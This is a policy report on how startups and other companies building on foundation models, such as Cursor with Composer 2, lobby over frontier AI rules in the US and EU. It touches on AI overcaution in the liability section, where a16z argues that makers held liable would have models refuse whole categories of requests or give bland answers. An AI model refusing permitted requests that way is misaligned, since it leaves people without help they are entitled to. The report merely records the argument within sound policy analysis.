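# How companies that build on AI models influence the rules for frontier models

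## Companies that build on foundation models, and what frontier rules ask of whom

Most companies that sell artificial intelligence (AI) products build them on foundation models that others have trained. A foundation model is a large AI model trained for general use that can serve as the base of many products. A law firm's research assistant, a hospital's note-taking tool and a bank's chatbot may all run on the same model. The industry calls the companies that make such products the application layer, and they range from two-person startups to established software firms.

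Governments in the United States and the European Union have written rules for the makers of frontier models, which are among the most capable foundation models of their time. The rules target severe harm, such as the use of models to build biological weapons or carry out large cyberattacks. Few of the rules directly bind companies that build on foundation models. These companies still lobby over them, because a rule that binds a supplier can change what the supplier charges, what it offers and which losses it agrees to cover.

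Nobody seems to have a reliable count of the companies that build on models. *AI policy impacts startup competitiveness*, a 2026 briefing from Engine, an American group that lobbies for startups, puts most startups in this category but gives no number. The closest figure comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Rijo (2026), in *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*, reports that the company had 11,900 customers spending more than $100,000. That total includes firms that only use Claude in the office, and it excludes smaller startups and other developers' customers.

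The figures on makers are better. The research group Epoch AI identified 33 models trained with at least 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP (floating-point operations, the individual calculations in training), all made by about a dozen developers. The list stops around mid-2025 and covers only publicly disclosed models, so the true number is higher by now. Builders probably still outnumber makers by hundreds to one or more.

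### One product and its supply chain

Cursor, which sells a code editor with AI built in, is a well-documented example of a company that builds on another company's model. In March 2026 it released Composer 2, a model that writes, tests and repairs software on a programmer's instructions. According to Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the company compared possible base models on its own tests of coding knowledge and on how well they would run in service, then chose Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot.

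Cursor then trained Kimi further, in two stages. It first continued the model's general training on a large body of data that was mostly code. It then used reinforcement learning, in which the model attempted realistic programming tasks in a copy of Cursor's working environment and the training process strengthened whatever behaviour had produced good code. A company that adapts another company's model before offering it in a product is a downstream developer. Many downstream developers only fine-tune the model, which is lighter training on a smaller body of data, but Cursor did much more. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* quotes a Cursor vice-president as saying that the base model accounted for about a quarter of the computing behind the final product, which would mean that Cursor used roughly three times as much computation as Moonshot had.

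Fireworks AI, a hosting company, ran the model and supplied the computing capacity. Kimi K2.5 has about a trillion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and a model that large needs a great many specialised chips to answer at a useful speed. In Fireworks AI's *Cursor Composer 2*, Cursor's research lead, Federico Cassano, explains why Cursor didn't do this in-house: "We have finite engineers like everybody else."

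Customers are at the end of the chain. A bank that buys the editor for its programmers is a deployer, meaning an organisation that uses an AI system in its own work or offers it to its customers. The programmers are end users. Individuals can be customers too. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an article on the successor model Composer 2.5, lists subscriptions from $20 a month for individuals, teams and enterprises. Engine describes a longer chain, in which an architect draws floor plans with one startup's tool. That tool builds on a second startup's construction model, and the second startup uses a third to store and label its training data.

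Customers do not always know whose model they are using. Cursor's launch announcement for Composer 2 did not mention that it was built on Kimi, a Chinese model, and Cursor confirmed the connection only after outsiders had noticed it. A bank that signed up on launch day would have had trouble telling which company to ask about a fault.

### API access and open weights

A company that does not train a model from scratch can get one in two ways, and Cursor has used both.

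API access is paid use of a model that stays on its maker's servers. (An application programming interface, or API, lets one program send requests to another.) The buyer's product sends text to the maker and receives an answer, and the buyer pays according to the amount of text. The buyer needs no chips of its own and can switch to a better model within a day. But the maker can raise the price, cap the volume, retire a version the product relies on, or release a rival product. Cursor, for example, competes with Anthropic and OpenAI while depending on their models, as The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) points out, and it has little freedom over its own prices because both suppliers offer cheap flat-rate plans.

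Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market concentration implications of foundation models*, gave an economic reason to expect this kind of dependence. Training a leading model has an enormous fixed cost, but each further use costs little, so the average cost falls as sales grow and the market tends towards one or a few suppliers. They worried that these suppliers would extend their power into downstream markets, and suggested treating them somewhat like public utilities, with equal access rights for customers. They also expected fierce competition among models slightly behind the frontier, including the open ones. Their market data are more than three years old.

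The maker of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters, or weights, so that anyone can download, run and change the model. No supplier can take back a copy that a company already has, and the savings can be large. Fireworks AI says Composer 2 costs a sixth to a tenth as much to run as comparable frontier coding models, though Fireworks sells the service and has an incentive to pick a flattering comparison.

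A company that builds on an open-weight model still depends on others, though for different things. It needs a host or its own hardware, and it needs somebody to keep publishing new models, since a frozen one soon falls behind. It may also need a contract. In a statement that the programmer Simon Willison (2026) reproduced, Moonshot described Cursor's use of Kimi through Fireworks as "part of an authorized commercial partnership". Downloaded copies also make safety harder to manage, because the maker cannot recall them, repair them or see what people do with them. This is why some proposed rules single out open weights.

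Cursor, a customer of the model makers in March, has since become part of one. On 14 August 2026, Cursor (2026) announced that SpaceX, which makes the Grok models, had completed its purchase of the company, and that Cursor would now have the chips to build stronger models. Any list of companies that build on models therefore describes them only at one point in time.

### What the rules require, and from whom

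Laws set different criteria for which model makers they cover, usually based on the amount of computation used to train a model or the company's revenue. The duties, whether in force or proposed, fall into six main kinds.

- Published safety frameworks. The maker must publish its plan for finding and limiting severe risks from its models. Companies that build on the model feel this only if the maker passes on the cost.
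- Incident reports. The maker must tell a public authority about serious failures. It may in turn write contracts that oblige its customers to tell it what went wrong in their products.
- Audits. An outside reviewer checks whether the maker does what its framework promises. The maker bears the expense first, and its customers may share it through the price.
- Testing before release. The maker or a government body tests a new model for dangerous abilities before it goes on sale. Customers may have to wait, or the maker may choose a staged release, giving the model to selected users first and to everyone else later.
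- Limits on open weights. The law forbids a maker to publish the weights of certain models, or sets conditions for doing so. The duty falls on the maker, but downstream developers can lose a source of supply.
- Liability. The law settles who pays when a model contributes to harm. A rule of this kind can bind any company in the chain, and what it takes off one company it usually puts on another.

American states have so far adopted the milder measures. Engine lists safety plans, transparency reports, reports of "critical incidents" and whistleblower protections as enacted. Other proposals include audit requirements and developer liability, which Engine considers the most likely to affect the cost and availability of the models that startups use. This is plausible, but Engine does not estimate how much of the added cost developers would pass on.

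A downstream developer that changes a model enough can also become subject to the duties of a model maker. When Epoch AI compiled its list, discussion of the EU's AI Act suggested that regulators would not treat a fine-tuned version as a separate model unless the changes significantly altered its risk. This matters for a company that trains a model as heavily as Cursor did, but hardly for one that adds a little training data.

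Frontier rules are separate from rules on the use of AI in decisions about jobs, loans, housing or medical care. Rules on use often bind downstream developers and deployers directly, and Engine cites estimates that initial compliance costs tens of thousands of dollars. A startup that complains about "AI regulation" may mean either kind.

### Three interests that follow from dependence

A company that rents or downloads its most important component has reason to care about openness, about the speed of releases and about liability.

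Open models matter even to a company that never downloads one, because being able to switch gives it bargaining power. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (June 2026) quoted Matt Rogers, head of the startup Mill, who called the risk of business customers moving to cheaper models "existential" and said some open models were "as good without the price tag". If a law removed the best open models from the market, customers who pay for API access could no longer threaten to switch to them.

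Release speed matters because customers judge a product largely by the model inside it. If a test delays a new model by a month, every company that builds on it waits a month for the improvement, but none falls behind rivals that use the same supplier. If the maker gives the model to chosen partners during that month, the other companies have to compete with stronger products, possibly including the maker's own. A maker also has commercial reasons to serve its biggest customers first. Sacra, a firm that analyses private companies, reports that Anthropic's five largest customers brought in about 25% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. So a small company may be able to accept pre-release testing and still object strongly to staged release.

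Companies that build on foundation models care about liability because they sell something they cannot fully inspect. Customers will usually seek compensation first from the company that sold them the product, because their contract is with that company. When the fault lay in the model, the seller would like to pass the claim on to the model's developer.

These interests can conflict within a single company. Suppose a coding assistant deletes a hospital's appointment records, and the hospital demands compensation from the company that sold the assistant. If the assistant ran on an unmodified model from a large API supplier, the seller could at least try to recover the money from that supplier, a rich company that trained the model and had full control over it. With a product like Composer 2, that attempt looks much weaker, because the maker of the base model could say that somebody else did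 most of the training, and the host could say that it only ran the model it was given.

Changing the law to help the seller would also have a drawback. A maker that gives its weights away earns nothing from most of the products built on them, and it might well stop publishing them if it had to answer for all those products. Engine makes a similar argument, warning that liability for what end users do would hurt the supply of models, especially open-source ones. The company in the example would therefore struggle to get both a cheap open model and a large supplier that takes responsibility for it, and its engineers and lawyers might well respond differently to a government consultation.

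A company's interest in releasing quickly similarly conflicts with its interest in limiting liability. Testing before release delays the product, but it can find a defect that the company would otherwise learn about from its customers.

### Why buyers and makers lobby differently

In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that an industry as a rule acquires regulation for its own benefit. He listed what an industry will seek from the state if it has the power: subsidies, control over the entry of new rivals, help in fixing prices, and measures that affect substitutes and complements (goods that people use together). In his example, butter producers want to suppress margarine and encourage bread. If his argument holds for AI, established model makers could gain from rules that keep new makers out, while companies that buy models would lose from them,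 since they want their main input to be cheap and available from many sellers.

Stigler found some evidence of such resistance among buyers in the history of occupational licensing. In one of his samples, only veterinarians had a well-defined group of customers, livestock farmers, and states with more livestock relative to their rural population began licensing veterinarians later. About 40% of practitioners in licensed professions were employees, compared with nearly 90% in unlicensed ones. Stigler argued that businesses that hire a profession have the motive and means to fight a rule that would make its services more expensive, while people who occasionally hire a dentist do not. His data were crude, as he admitted, and many of his statistical results were weak.

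Later economists have also found his main claim too sweeping. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) describes the economist Sam Peltzman's softer version, in which a rule may do good on balance and still favour large firms, which can more easily afford to comply. His examples include the American requirement to prove that new drugs are safe and effective. Peltzman's version fits frontier rules better because it leaves open whether a given rule reduces harm, while still explaining why a buyer might worry about how many suppliers will be left.

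Olson (1965), in *The Logic of Collective Action*, showed why large groups often fail to organise around a common interest even when every member would gain. Suppose a change in the law is worth *V* to a whole group, a campaign for it costs *C*, and one firm would receive a fraction *F* of the gain. That firm will pay for the campaign by itself only if *F* × *V* is greater than *C*. To use invented figures, suppose 10,000 startups would each save $2,000 a year and the campaign costs $1 million. Together they would save $20 million in the first year, but no single startup will spend $1 million to save $2,000 a year, and each would enjoy the saving anyway if the others paid. A model maker that stood to save $5 million would pay for the campaign itself. An investor with stakes in hundreds of the startups has more reason to contribute than any one of them.

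Olson saw two ways for a large group to overcome the problem. It can compel its members to pay, as unions and some bar associations did, or it can offer them benefits that non-members can't get. The American Medical Association attracted doctors with technical journals and help against malpractice suits, and Olson thought its political power was a by-product of those services.

Associations that claimed to represent business as a whole faced the same difficulty, and the ones Olson examined depended on a few very large firms. The National Association of Manufacturers had a few thousand members at the time, and about 5% of them contributed about half of its money. Fewer than 1% of members had supplied 63% of its directors.

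## The case for regulating how AI is used, not how models are developed

Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), one of the largest venture capital firms, has reason to pay for startups' lobbying. In July 2024 its founders announced in *The Little Tech Agenda* that they would fight for startups in politics (Andreessen and Horowitz, 2024). They called startups Little Tech, to distinguish them from Big Tech, and described bad government policies as the "#1 threat" to them. Their main complaint was regulatory capture, in which large companies get the government to adopt rules that newcomers can't meet. They promised to support or oppose politicians on this issue alone, regardless of party.

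Three other groups make similar arguments. Y Combinator invests in startups at their earliest stage and counted about 5,000 in its network by 2024. The American Innovators Network (AIN), like Engine, lobbies for startups. Of the four, a16z has developed its position most fully. It argues that the law should punish people who use AI to do harm and put few duties on those who develop models.

### Punishing harmful use

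In *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development* (2025), Matt Perault, a16z's head of AI policy, argues that the law should target harmful uses of AI rather than how developers build models. If someone injures a person with a hammer, the law punishes the attacker and has no special rules for how companies make hammers. In the 1990s Congress helped the internet grow without regulating TCP/IP, the protocol that computers use to exchange data, and ordinary law still applied online. Fraud and discrimination are illegal whatever tool the offender uses, so Perault would rather train and fund prosecutors than write rules for developers. In a podcast by Frazier, Perault and Patja (2025), *Matt Perault on the Little Tech Agenda*, he called rules on model development "essentially just a tax on math".

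His history is selective. American law does control how manufacturers make aircraft, cars and medicines, and those rules apply before anyone is harmed. Much of the dispute is about whether a frontier model is more like a hammer or an airliner, and the analogy can't settle that.

These groups also mean something narrower by "regulating use" than the phrase suggests. They favour punishment after harm occurs and mostly dislike preventive rules, such as requiring employers to test hiring software for bias before relying on it. Engine objects that state rules on "consequential decisions" about jobs, housing or health cover harmless tools that only assist a human. In *A Guide to Crafting a Liability Regime for AI*, a16z dismisses impact assessments and audits as "weak proxies for harm". Companies that build on models have their own reason to prefer punishment after the event, because preventive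 rules on use would often bind them directly.

### From a compliance cost to a worse deal for buyers

The economic argument starts from compliance costs that don't shrink with the company. In *What Counts as an AI Startup?*, the a16z investor Guido Appenzeller describes seven-person startups where most people have doctorates in computer science and nobody has a background in law. He says a single impact report is a major undertaking for them. Perault, who worked on an outside human-rights assessment while at Meta, adds that an audit takes staff time as well as fees, since somebody has to set up the auditor's meetings and explain how the company works. A hypothetical compliance cost of $1 million a year would be 20% of revenue for a company with $5 million in annual revenue and 0.001% for one with $100 billion.

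Some small developers would therefore give up, or never start. Perault expects consumers to have fewer choices if there are fewer model makers. A company that builds on models would also find it harder to threaten to switch to another maker. Engine worries about a more direct effect, that makers will pass on higher development costs.

The two routes don't fit together well. If a compliance cost is fixed, meaning it stays the same however much a maker sells, a maker that already charges its most profitable price gains nothing by charging more. Prices then rise only if makers leave the market or stay out of it. Makers are more likely to pass a cost on when it grows with sales or when they have been holding their prices down. Liability, one of the two duties that worry Engine most, grows with sales, but the other, a yearly audit, does not.

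The argument depends mainly on small developers leaving the market or staying out, but frontier rules mostly apply to companies that are already rich. Appenzeller replies that startups should be able to compete at the frontier too. He says a couple of PhD students can sometimes raise more than $100 million, enough to pay for a model that some people would call frontier. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, finds that foundation models have been a dynamic part of the AI market over the past three years, though several structural risks to competition persist. This is some evidence against the idea that the market is already closing, but it doesn't cover the effects of mandatory audits or broad liability.

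### Which companies to exempt

Lawmakers who hear this complaint often offer a threshold to exempt small companies. Appenzeller and Perault (2025) argue in *To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-based Thresholds* that thresholds based on training cost or compute would fail to exempt these companies.

Appenzeller and Perault object to cost thresholds because several companies may train one model in turn. If one developer spends $10 million refining a model on which another spent $40 million, lawmakers have to decide which sum counts. Cursor would face this question with Composer 2, since it did most of the training itself, on top of Moonshot's work. Their most extreme example is a model that DeepSeek made by training Meta's open-weight Llama on worked reasoning from a larger DeepSeek model. They estimate that the final training run probably cost less than $1,000, while all the research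 behind it, at both companies, cost close to $1 billion. A startup won't know whether the law covers it if it can't find out what earlier developers spent.

That is a good argument against a badly drafted law. A legislature could count only each company's own spending, but companies might then split the work among several firms, which a16z expects them to try.

Another weakness of compute thresholds is that they become outdated. Appenzeller calls any number that a legislature writes down today "just a time bomb", because chips keep getting faster. By his figures, Nvidia's H100 chip performs about 4 quadrillion operations a second, roughly a thousand times as many as chips did ten years earlier. At that speed, one H100 would need nearly 800 years to perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the threshold in President Biden's 2023 executive order. After another decade of equal progress, one chip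 would need between nine and ten months. The objection is therefore weak over two or three years but strong over ten. The EU's AI Act allows changes to its threshold of 10<sup>25</sup>, but Appenzeller and Perault doubt that any regulator could keep pace.

They prefer a revenue threshold. A company with large revenue has a product in use and can afford lawyers. The effect of such a threshold depends almost entirely on where it is set. They reject a Colorado proposal to exempt developers below $5 million, since many startups earn more than that. They view more favorably a Texas proposal set at $100 billion and the $550 billion cutoff in the American Innovation and Choice Online Act (AICOA), a federal competition bill. If the $550 billion figure meant annual revenue, it would exempt nearly every model maker in the world. When California chose $500 million for its disclosure law, a16z objected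 that one company with few employees had reached that annual rate in about 15 months and would now have the same duties as Google.

Compute is a rough guide to what a model can do, while revenue shows what its developer can afford. A startup with $100 million of investment and no sales might train a model capable of severe harm without being covered by a rule based on revenue. This gap would be a serious problem for a rule about biological weapons, though it matters little for one about consumer information. A proposal from the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, also targets companies, but on the grounds that rules on models and rules on uses may both fail to address the most worrying risks of frontier development.

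### Objections to transparency mandates

In April 2025, a16z answered a wave of disclosure bills with its own proposal, according to Axios' *Little tech counters AI transparency mandates* (2025). Perault gives two objections to the bills in *AI Model Facts*, one of which is cost. A company must check every statement it makes because the law penalises mistakes, and each of the fifty states may require different statements.

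Perault's other objection is constitutional. The First Amendment limits the government's power to make companies disclose information. Disclosure requirements are most likely to survive in court when the information is "purely factual and uncontroversial" and not too burdensome to supply. Perault cites two rulings by a federal appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, against California requirements that online businesses assess risks to children and that social media companies report how they moderate content. He infers that courts would also strike down a duty to speculate about a model's future dangers. LawAI, a legal research group, is less sure. It considers transparency laws still viable, though it finds the doctrine increasingly unpredictable. The Ninth Circuit is hearing a challenge by the model maker xAI to California's law on disclosing training data.

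Perault would instead have the maker of a base model publish a short fact sheet, with details such as the release date, the training data's cutoff date, the languages the model supports, where the company is headquartered and perhaps some standard test scores. A company that fine-tunes someone else's model would have to disclose at most what it knows about its own work. Buyers would find some of this useful, but the sheet would omit dangerous abilities, safety testing and the security of the weights, which Perault would leave to voluntary publication. The proposal probably wouldn't have required Cursor to tell customers that Composer 2 was built on a Chinese base model either.

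The cost objection is stronger against some bills than others. In *The startup struggle with AI transparency laws*, Engine criticizes AB 412, a California bill that would require developers to document every copyrighted work in their training data and identify each owner. Developers who failed to answer an owner's inquiry in time would owe at least $1,000 per violation. A small company could reasonably call that unworkable, but publishing a safety framework takes much less work.

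### When punishment comes too late, or finds nobody

A model can do harm before its maker sells it, as METR, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous abilities, argues in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025). Thieves may copy the weights, or an employee may misuse the model internally. A law against harmful use can punish the thief, who may well work for a foreign government, but it can't get the weights back. METR adds that testing before release does little to prevent theft either, so the remedy has to cover development.

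a16z has moved somewhat from its slogan on severe risks. In *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation*, it suggests that a federal technical office test models for abilities relevant to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks, and for the ability to evade human control. The roadmap doesn't require developers to hand over their models, and it doesn't say what should happen after a bad result. In the podcast episode *How Should AI Be Regulated?*, Perault and two colleagues argue for focusing on harmful use until people better understand AI's marginal risk, the danger it adds to what was already possible. They also think companies would easily find loopholes in development rules. Appenzeller adds that criminals can get powerful models from abroad. This argument is persuasive for abilities that foreign open-weight models already have, but it fails for a model that is ahead of them,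 which is also the one most worth stealing.

Another objection, from the economics of law, is that responsibility should fall on whoever can prevent a harm most cheaply. Suppose, with invented figures, that a certain kind of input makes a model reveal private data. The maker could repair the fault for $2 million. If it doesn't, 5,000 companies that build on the model must each spend $10,000 on a filter, or $50 million in all. Regulating only the final use makes the more expensive solution likelier, because few of those companies are big enough to pressure the maker into repairing the fault.

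The liability guide grants that this reasoning has "intuitive appeal", but argues that makers who had to pay for their users' wrongdoing would overreact by refusing whole categories of request or giving bland answers. It adds that startups would be less able than incumbents to bear the legal risk. a16z proposes a presumption that users are responsible for what they prompt a model to produce, which a court could set aside where the developer was clearly at fault. This is a fair answer for deliberate misuse, but nobody misused anything in the invented example. The two sides are closer on defects of that kind than the slogan suggests, because a16z accepts a familiar product liability test based on whether the maker could have chosen a safer design whose benefits outweighed its costs.

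Enforcers may also be unable to punish an attacker who hides, lives abroad or has no money. Leicht, in *AI Is Not A Product*, expects AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, to make this worse, because some will act for many users at once and others will follow instructions so vague that no one person plausibly decided what they did. The answer from a16z is to give enforcers more staff, money and technical skill. That would probably help a great deal against fraud, where catching enough offenders deters others. It would help much less against somebody willing to start a pandemic, and catching that person afterwards would not undo the damage.

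### Where the groups differ

Engine wrote in its *Startup Policy Agenda* that "no one can credibly speak for all of 'Little Tech.'" On child safety, a16z and AIN both make an exception to the doctrine and accept preventive duties on products. Both want parental controls and clear notices for users under 18, and a16z would bar children under 13 unless a parent consents. Engine is warier, and warns in *Digesting Trump’s AI wishlist for Congress* that broad age-verification requirements would add costs, slow a startup's growth and threaten users' privacy. Engine and a16z are closer than they appear, because a16z's extra duties for teenagers would apply only when a provider knows that a user is a minor.

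All three groups want Congress to set a national standard, but they describe it differently. Engine opposes a new AI regulator and asks for strong pre-emption, under which federal law would displace state laws. a16z wants Congress to govern development and states to keep their power over harmful use. AIN's *AI Entrepreneurs Need Champions in Congress* calls for a national policy that "regulates the design, construction, and performance" of models, which on its face is the opposite of a16z's slogan. AIN probably means that Congress should keep states out of this area, since it also wants states to keep authority over harms from use. But a legislator who took the words literally could write a demanding safety law.

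Competition policy divides startup advocates more sharply. In *Why YC went to DC*, Garry Tan (2024), who runs Y Combinator, asked for "forceful remedies" against the largest technology companies. He wanted them to open their systems to other companies' products and stop favouring their own, much as AICOA would have required. In *Questions for the Record*, his 2025 written answers to senators, Tan praised the EU's Digital Markets Act, which puts such duties on dominant platforms. He cited a startup that could detect faked voices on phone calls but gave up its consumer product because Apple doesn't let other companies' apps access live call audio. By contrast, ACT, a trade association that also represents small technology companies, helped lead a coalition letter against AICOA, arguing that such rules raise costs for small developers who rely on the big platforms.

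Y Combinator demands preventive rules about how companies design their products, so it can't object to preventive rules as such. Ramzanali and Wheeler (2026), in *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners*, propose a similar duty for model makers, which would bar them from unjust discrimination in price, speed or quality against the companies that build on their models. A startup that rents its model from a competitor could strongly support that duty while opposing every safety rule on the same supplier.

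## The case for placing duties on the largest model makers

Some small European companies that build on models wanted stricter legal duties for model makers, as long as these applied only to the largest. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, whose network includes 45,000 small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs), argued for this while the EU was negotiating its AI Act. Its 2022 statement, *General-Purpose AI fit for European small-scale innovators*, warned that the Act could give its members duties they lacked the means to meet.

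The Act's first draft put its main duties on products with high-risk uses, such as hiring. A ten-person startup might sell software for ranking job applicants and rent the model inside it through an API. The startup would have to answer for the quality of the training data, document how the system works and ensure that it is accurate and robust. But it would never have seen the model's training data, and it couldn't rebuild the model to make it more robust. It would also have to vouch for the maker's risk management and quality control, for which, the alliance wrote, it would depend entirely on the maker's "good faith".

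Even where compliance was possible, hundreds of companies might each have to check the same model. The alliance therefore wanted the makers of cutting-edge models to carry "a fair share of the burden" by making their models conform to European requirements, as far as possible, before selling them. Its *AI Act Open Letter Supporting AI Innovators*, signed by 60 companies and associations, listed the same idea among seven demands, which also included fines scaled to a company's size and a place for SMEs in standard-setting.

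### Outside assessment for very large models only

In November 2023 the French, German and Italian governments proposed that model makers regulate themselves through company pledges and codes of conduct, according to Silicon Republic's *European SMEs raise issue with potential AI Act changes* (2023). Companies selling high-risk products would still have had binding duties, so the startup in the example would have answered to regulators for a model whose maker had made only voluntary commitments.

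In *Tiered based regulation of AI foundation models to support SME innovation*, the alliance objected that large makers would shift responsibility for compliance to their customers. It asked that very large models undergo third-party conformity assessment, in which an independent body checks a product against the law's requirements.

In the same statement, the alliance asked for less regulation almost everywhere else. It welcomed deregulation for startups and medium-sized companies that make models. It also wanted a precise definition of high-risk uses, because researchers had found that the original definition might cover up to 58% of AI systems. The alliance's president, Oliver Grün, said that the law should regulate applications according to their risk, and base models only "if they dominate the market". The alliance was trying to move work from its members to their largest suppliers,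 and its proposals could well have reduced the total amount of regulation.

The alliance suggested defining very large models by thresholds for computing power and the numbers of end users and business users, but it proposed no figures. It took the approach from the Digital Markets Act, which presumes that a platform is an important gateway if it has at least 45 million monthly end users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU.

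Counting business users makes sense if the aim is to avoid duplicated work. Suppose, with invented figures, that an outside assessment costs the maker €2 million and saves each business customer €20,000 on its own checks. The assessment breaks even at 100 customers, but with only 50 it costs €1 million more than it saves. On this reasoning, exempting small model makers avoids assessments that cost more than they save, as well as helping European startups.

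But like revenue, the count is a poor guide to severe harm, because a dangerous model may have few customers, and it has none before its release. Compute is the only one of the three measures that works before release. The alliance called its thresholds "complementary" but did not say whether passing one would be enough. A law that required all three would miss a dangerous model with few or no customers, and so would Grün's condition of market dominance.

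The exemption also fits badly with the alliance's other argument, that product companies can't comply without the maker's help. A startup that builds on a small maker's model can't see the training data either. It would have no assessment to show its customers, and cautious customers might prefer products built on models that had passed one. The exemption is meant to help new European makers, but it could lead some of their buyers to switch to the American companies that the duties were supposed to restrain.

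An assessment of the model also wouldn't finish the startup's own work. An assessor could examine the training data and test for general faults, but wouldn't know how the startup instructs the model to rank nurses for a particular hospital.

### What the large model makers wanted

Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate influence in the EU, obtained several of the makers' position papers from the Swedish government through freedom of information requests. It published them in November 2023 with its investigation *Byte by byte*. In early September, Google wrote that the Act should cover only the most capable foundation models, and only "when they are deployed for high-risk uses". Microsoft had told the European Commission in March that regulation should address the risk of applications rather than the technology. Meta sent governments a 134-page table with its own wording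 for dozens of articles.

Corporate Europe Observatory describes all this as an attempt to put the burden of compliance on deployers. That description fits Google's September position, because the company that chooses a high-risk use is seldom the one that trained the model. It fits Microsoft less well, because by mid-October Microsoft accepted that the Act should cover the most capable models. Microsoft had also asked negotiators to remove references to independent experts. That autumn, Microsoft and DIGITAL SME seem to have disagreed less about whether the largest models should be subject to duties than about who should check them.

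That October, Google argued in *Considerations regarding a tiered approach for foundation models and general purpose AI* that neither compute nor the number of users measures risk. Two makers might train models with equal compute, but only one might screen its data and test its model for safety. A model with few users can have large consequences if those users make decisions in critical sectors, while millions of people may use another for trivial tasks. Users are also hard to count when a model runs inside many other companies' products. These are good objections to using size as a measure of danger, but they have less force against DIGITAL SME's purpose, because the number of business users roughly shows how many companies rely on the maker's work.

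Google preferred to classify models by how they perform in tests, which it compared to crash-testing cars instead of inspecting how manufacturers build them. But it opposed compulsory testing by outsiders because the industry had no settled standards, qualified testers might be scarce, and testers could learn competing companies' secrets. The first two were serious problems in 2023. However, the car analogy supports DIGITAL SME's position better than Google's, since a carmaker in the EU needs an authority's approval before it can sell a new type of car.

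Google also wanted makers to disclose how they search their models for weaknesses, a practice called red-teaming, but not what they find. It feared that publishing the results would help attackers. But the results are what matter most to the startup with the hiring software, and a maker could share many of them in confidence.

### Leaving the division to contracts

DIGITALEUROPE is a trade association whose members include Airbus, Apple, Google and SAP, according to Digital Watch's *Tech giants and digital associations warn EU against overregulation of AI*. On 23 November 2023 it published *Let's give AI in Europe a fighting chance*, a statement with 33 signatories, mostly national industry associations. The signatories wanted the rules for foundation models to cover only transparency, and said nobody could measure whether a model was "high-impact". They also wanted the EU's AI Act to let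 companies divide responsibilities among themselves.

Both associations appealed to the costs that small companies face. DIGITALEUROPE cited an estimate that a 50-person company would spend well over €300,000 to bring one AI product to market, and concluded that the EU should cut the rules. DIGITAL SME concluded instead that large model makers should do more of the work.

Dividing duties by contract works when both sides can bargain. Airbus can refuse to buy a model until the supplier hands over its test results. A ten-person startup that signs up online accepts the supplier's standard terms, including how they divide the duties. This is DIGITAL SME's best argument for dividing duties by law, and DIGITALEUROPE doesn't answer it in its statement.

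Some opponents of stricter model rules accepted that customers needed help. Six technology associations, including the Business Software Alliance (BSA), issued a *Joint Industry Statement on the EU AI Act* (2023) four days after DIGITALEUROPE issued its statement. They objected to classifying models as "highly capable", but asked for a formal mechanism for makers to tell deployers about a model's abilities and limits.

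Companies that depend on a supplier don't always want it regulated. The European Round Table for Industry (2023), a group of large industrial companies, argued that stricter duties on foundation models would regulate the technology instead of the risk of its use. Such companies can often protect their own interests in negotiations, and they may care more about getting new models quickly.

### Duties according to role

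BSA represents business software companies, many of which build on other companies' models. OpenAI and Microsoft are also members, as MLex's *Business Software Alliance calls for US AI law 'preemption with precision'* notes, so BSA doesn't speak only for buyers. It argues that each company's duties should follow from what it knows and controls.

In *AI Developers and Deployers* (2023), BSA explained this using the example of a system that sorts loan applications. The developer knows what data it used to train the system but does not deal with the applicants. The bank decides who gets a loan, so it is better placed to judge whether its lending is fair. For high-risk uses, the developer would document the system's purpose, limitations, training data and tests before sale, and the bank would document how it uses and monitors the system. BSA supported compulsory impact assessments of this kind,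 which a16z dismisses.

Two roles don't cover a chain of model maker, product company and customer. BSA's *Effective Accountability Along the AI Value Chain* (2026) adds the integrator, which puts a model into its own application, such as a video-meeting company that uses somebody else's model to summarise conversations. An integrator knows what it changed, but usually knows little about how the maker trained the model or how customers will use the product.

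BSA's new integrator category is very broad, covering companies that only connect a model to an application as well as those that fine-tune or modify the model. Cursor, which did most of the training behind Composer 2, would presumably be an integrator for its Kimi base and a developer for the rest, but BSA gives no rule for separating the two roles. The roles also don't depend on company size, so a startup and Microsoft would have the same duties whenever they did the same job.

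A more serious gap for small buyers is that the 2026 paper describes what each company knows but doesn't require anyone to share it. Good documentation is of little use to the hiring startup if the maker doesn't share it. BSA signed the 2023 request for a formal way to share information, but the 2026 paper doesn't repeat that request.

Banks have the same difficulty, even with large legal departments. In June 2026 the Association for Financial Markets in Europe (AFME, 2026), which represents more than 150 banks and other market participants, commented on draft guidelines for the Act's transparency duties, such as telling people when they are dealing with AI. It said that downstream companies might not see enough of the technology inside the systems they buy, and might have to rely on the vendor's controls. It asked how model makers should build in transparency, given that the Act doesn't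 directly require them to do so at the model level. AFME's request was narrower than DIGITAL SME's, because it wanted usable controls and guidance rather than an outside assessment.

### After the Act

The final Act gave makers of general-purpose models some binding duties, and the dispute moved to a voluntary code of practice on how to meet them. Thirteen independent experts drafted the code with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders, including small and medium-sized enterprises, and delivered it in July 2025, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025).

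While the Code of Practice was being drafted, most of the groups that claimed to speak for downstream companies asked for lighter duties on model makers. *A Code of Practice that works for Europe* (2025), an April statement by Allied for Startups and 14 other associations, called the third draft heavy and complicated. Ten of the 15 had also signed DIGITALEUROPE's 2023 statement, so this was largely the same side as in the earlier debate. For downstream companies, the associations specifically requested legal certainty for those that fine-tune or modify a model, which might otherwise take on a maker's duties.

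A month later, Allied for Startups signed *Putting Simplification into Action* (2025) with BSA and eight other associations. They claimed to represent companies along the whole chain, and listed the requirement to use third parties in risk assessments as one of the draft's unnecessary burdens. DIGITAL SME, which had wanted a similar requirement for the largest models, signed neither statement.

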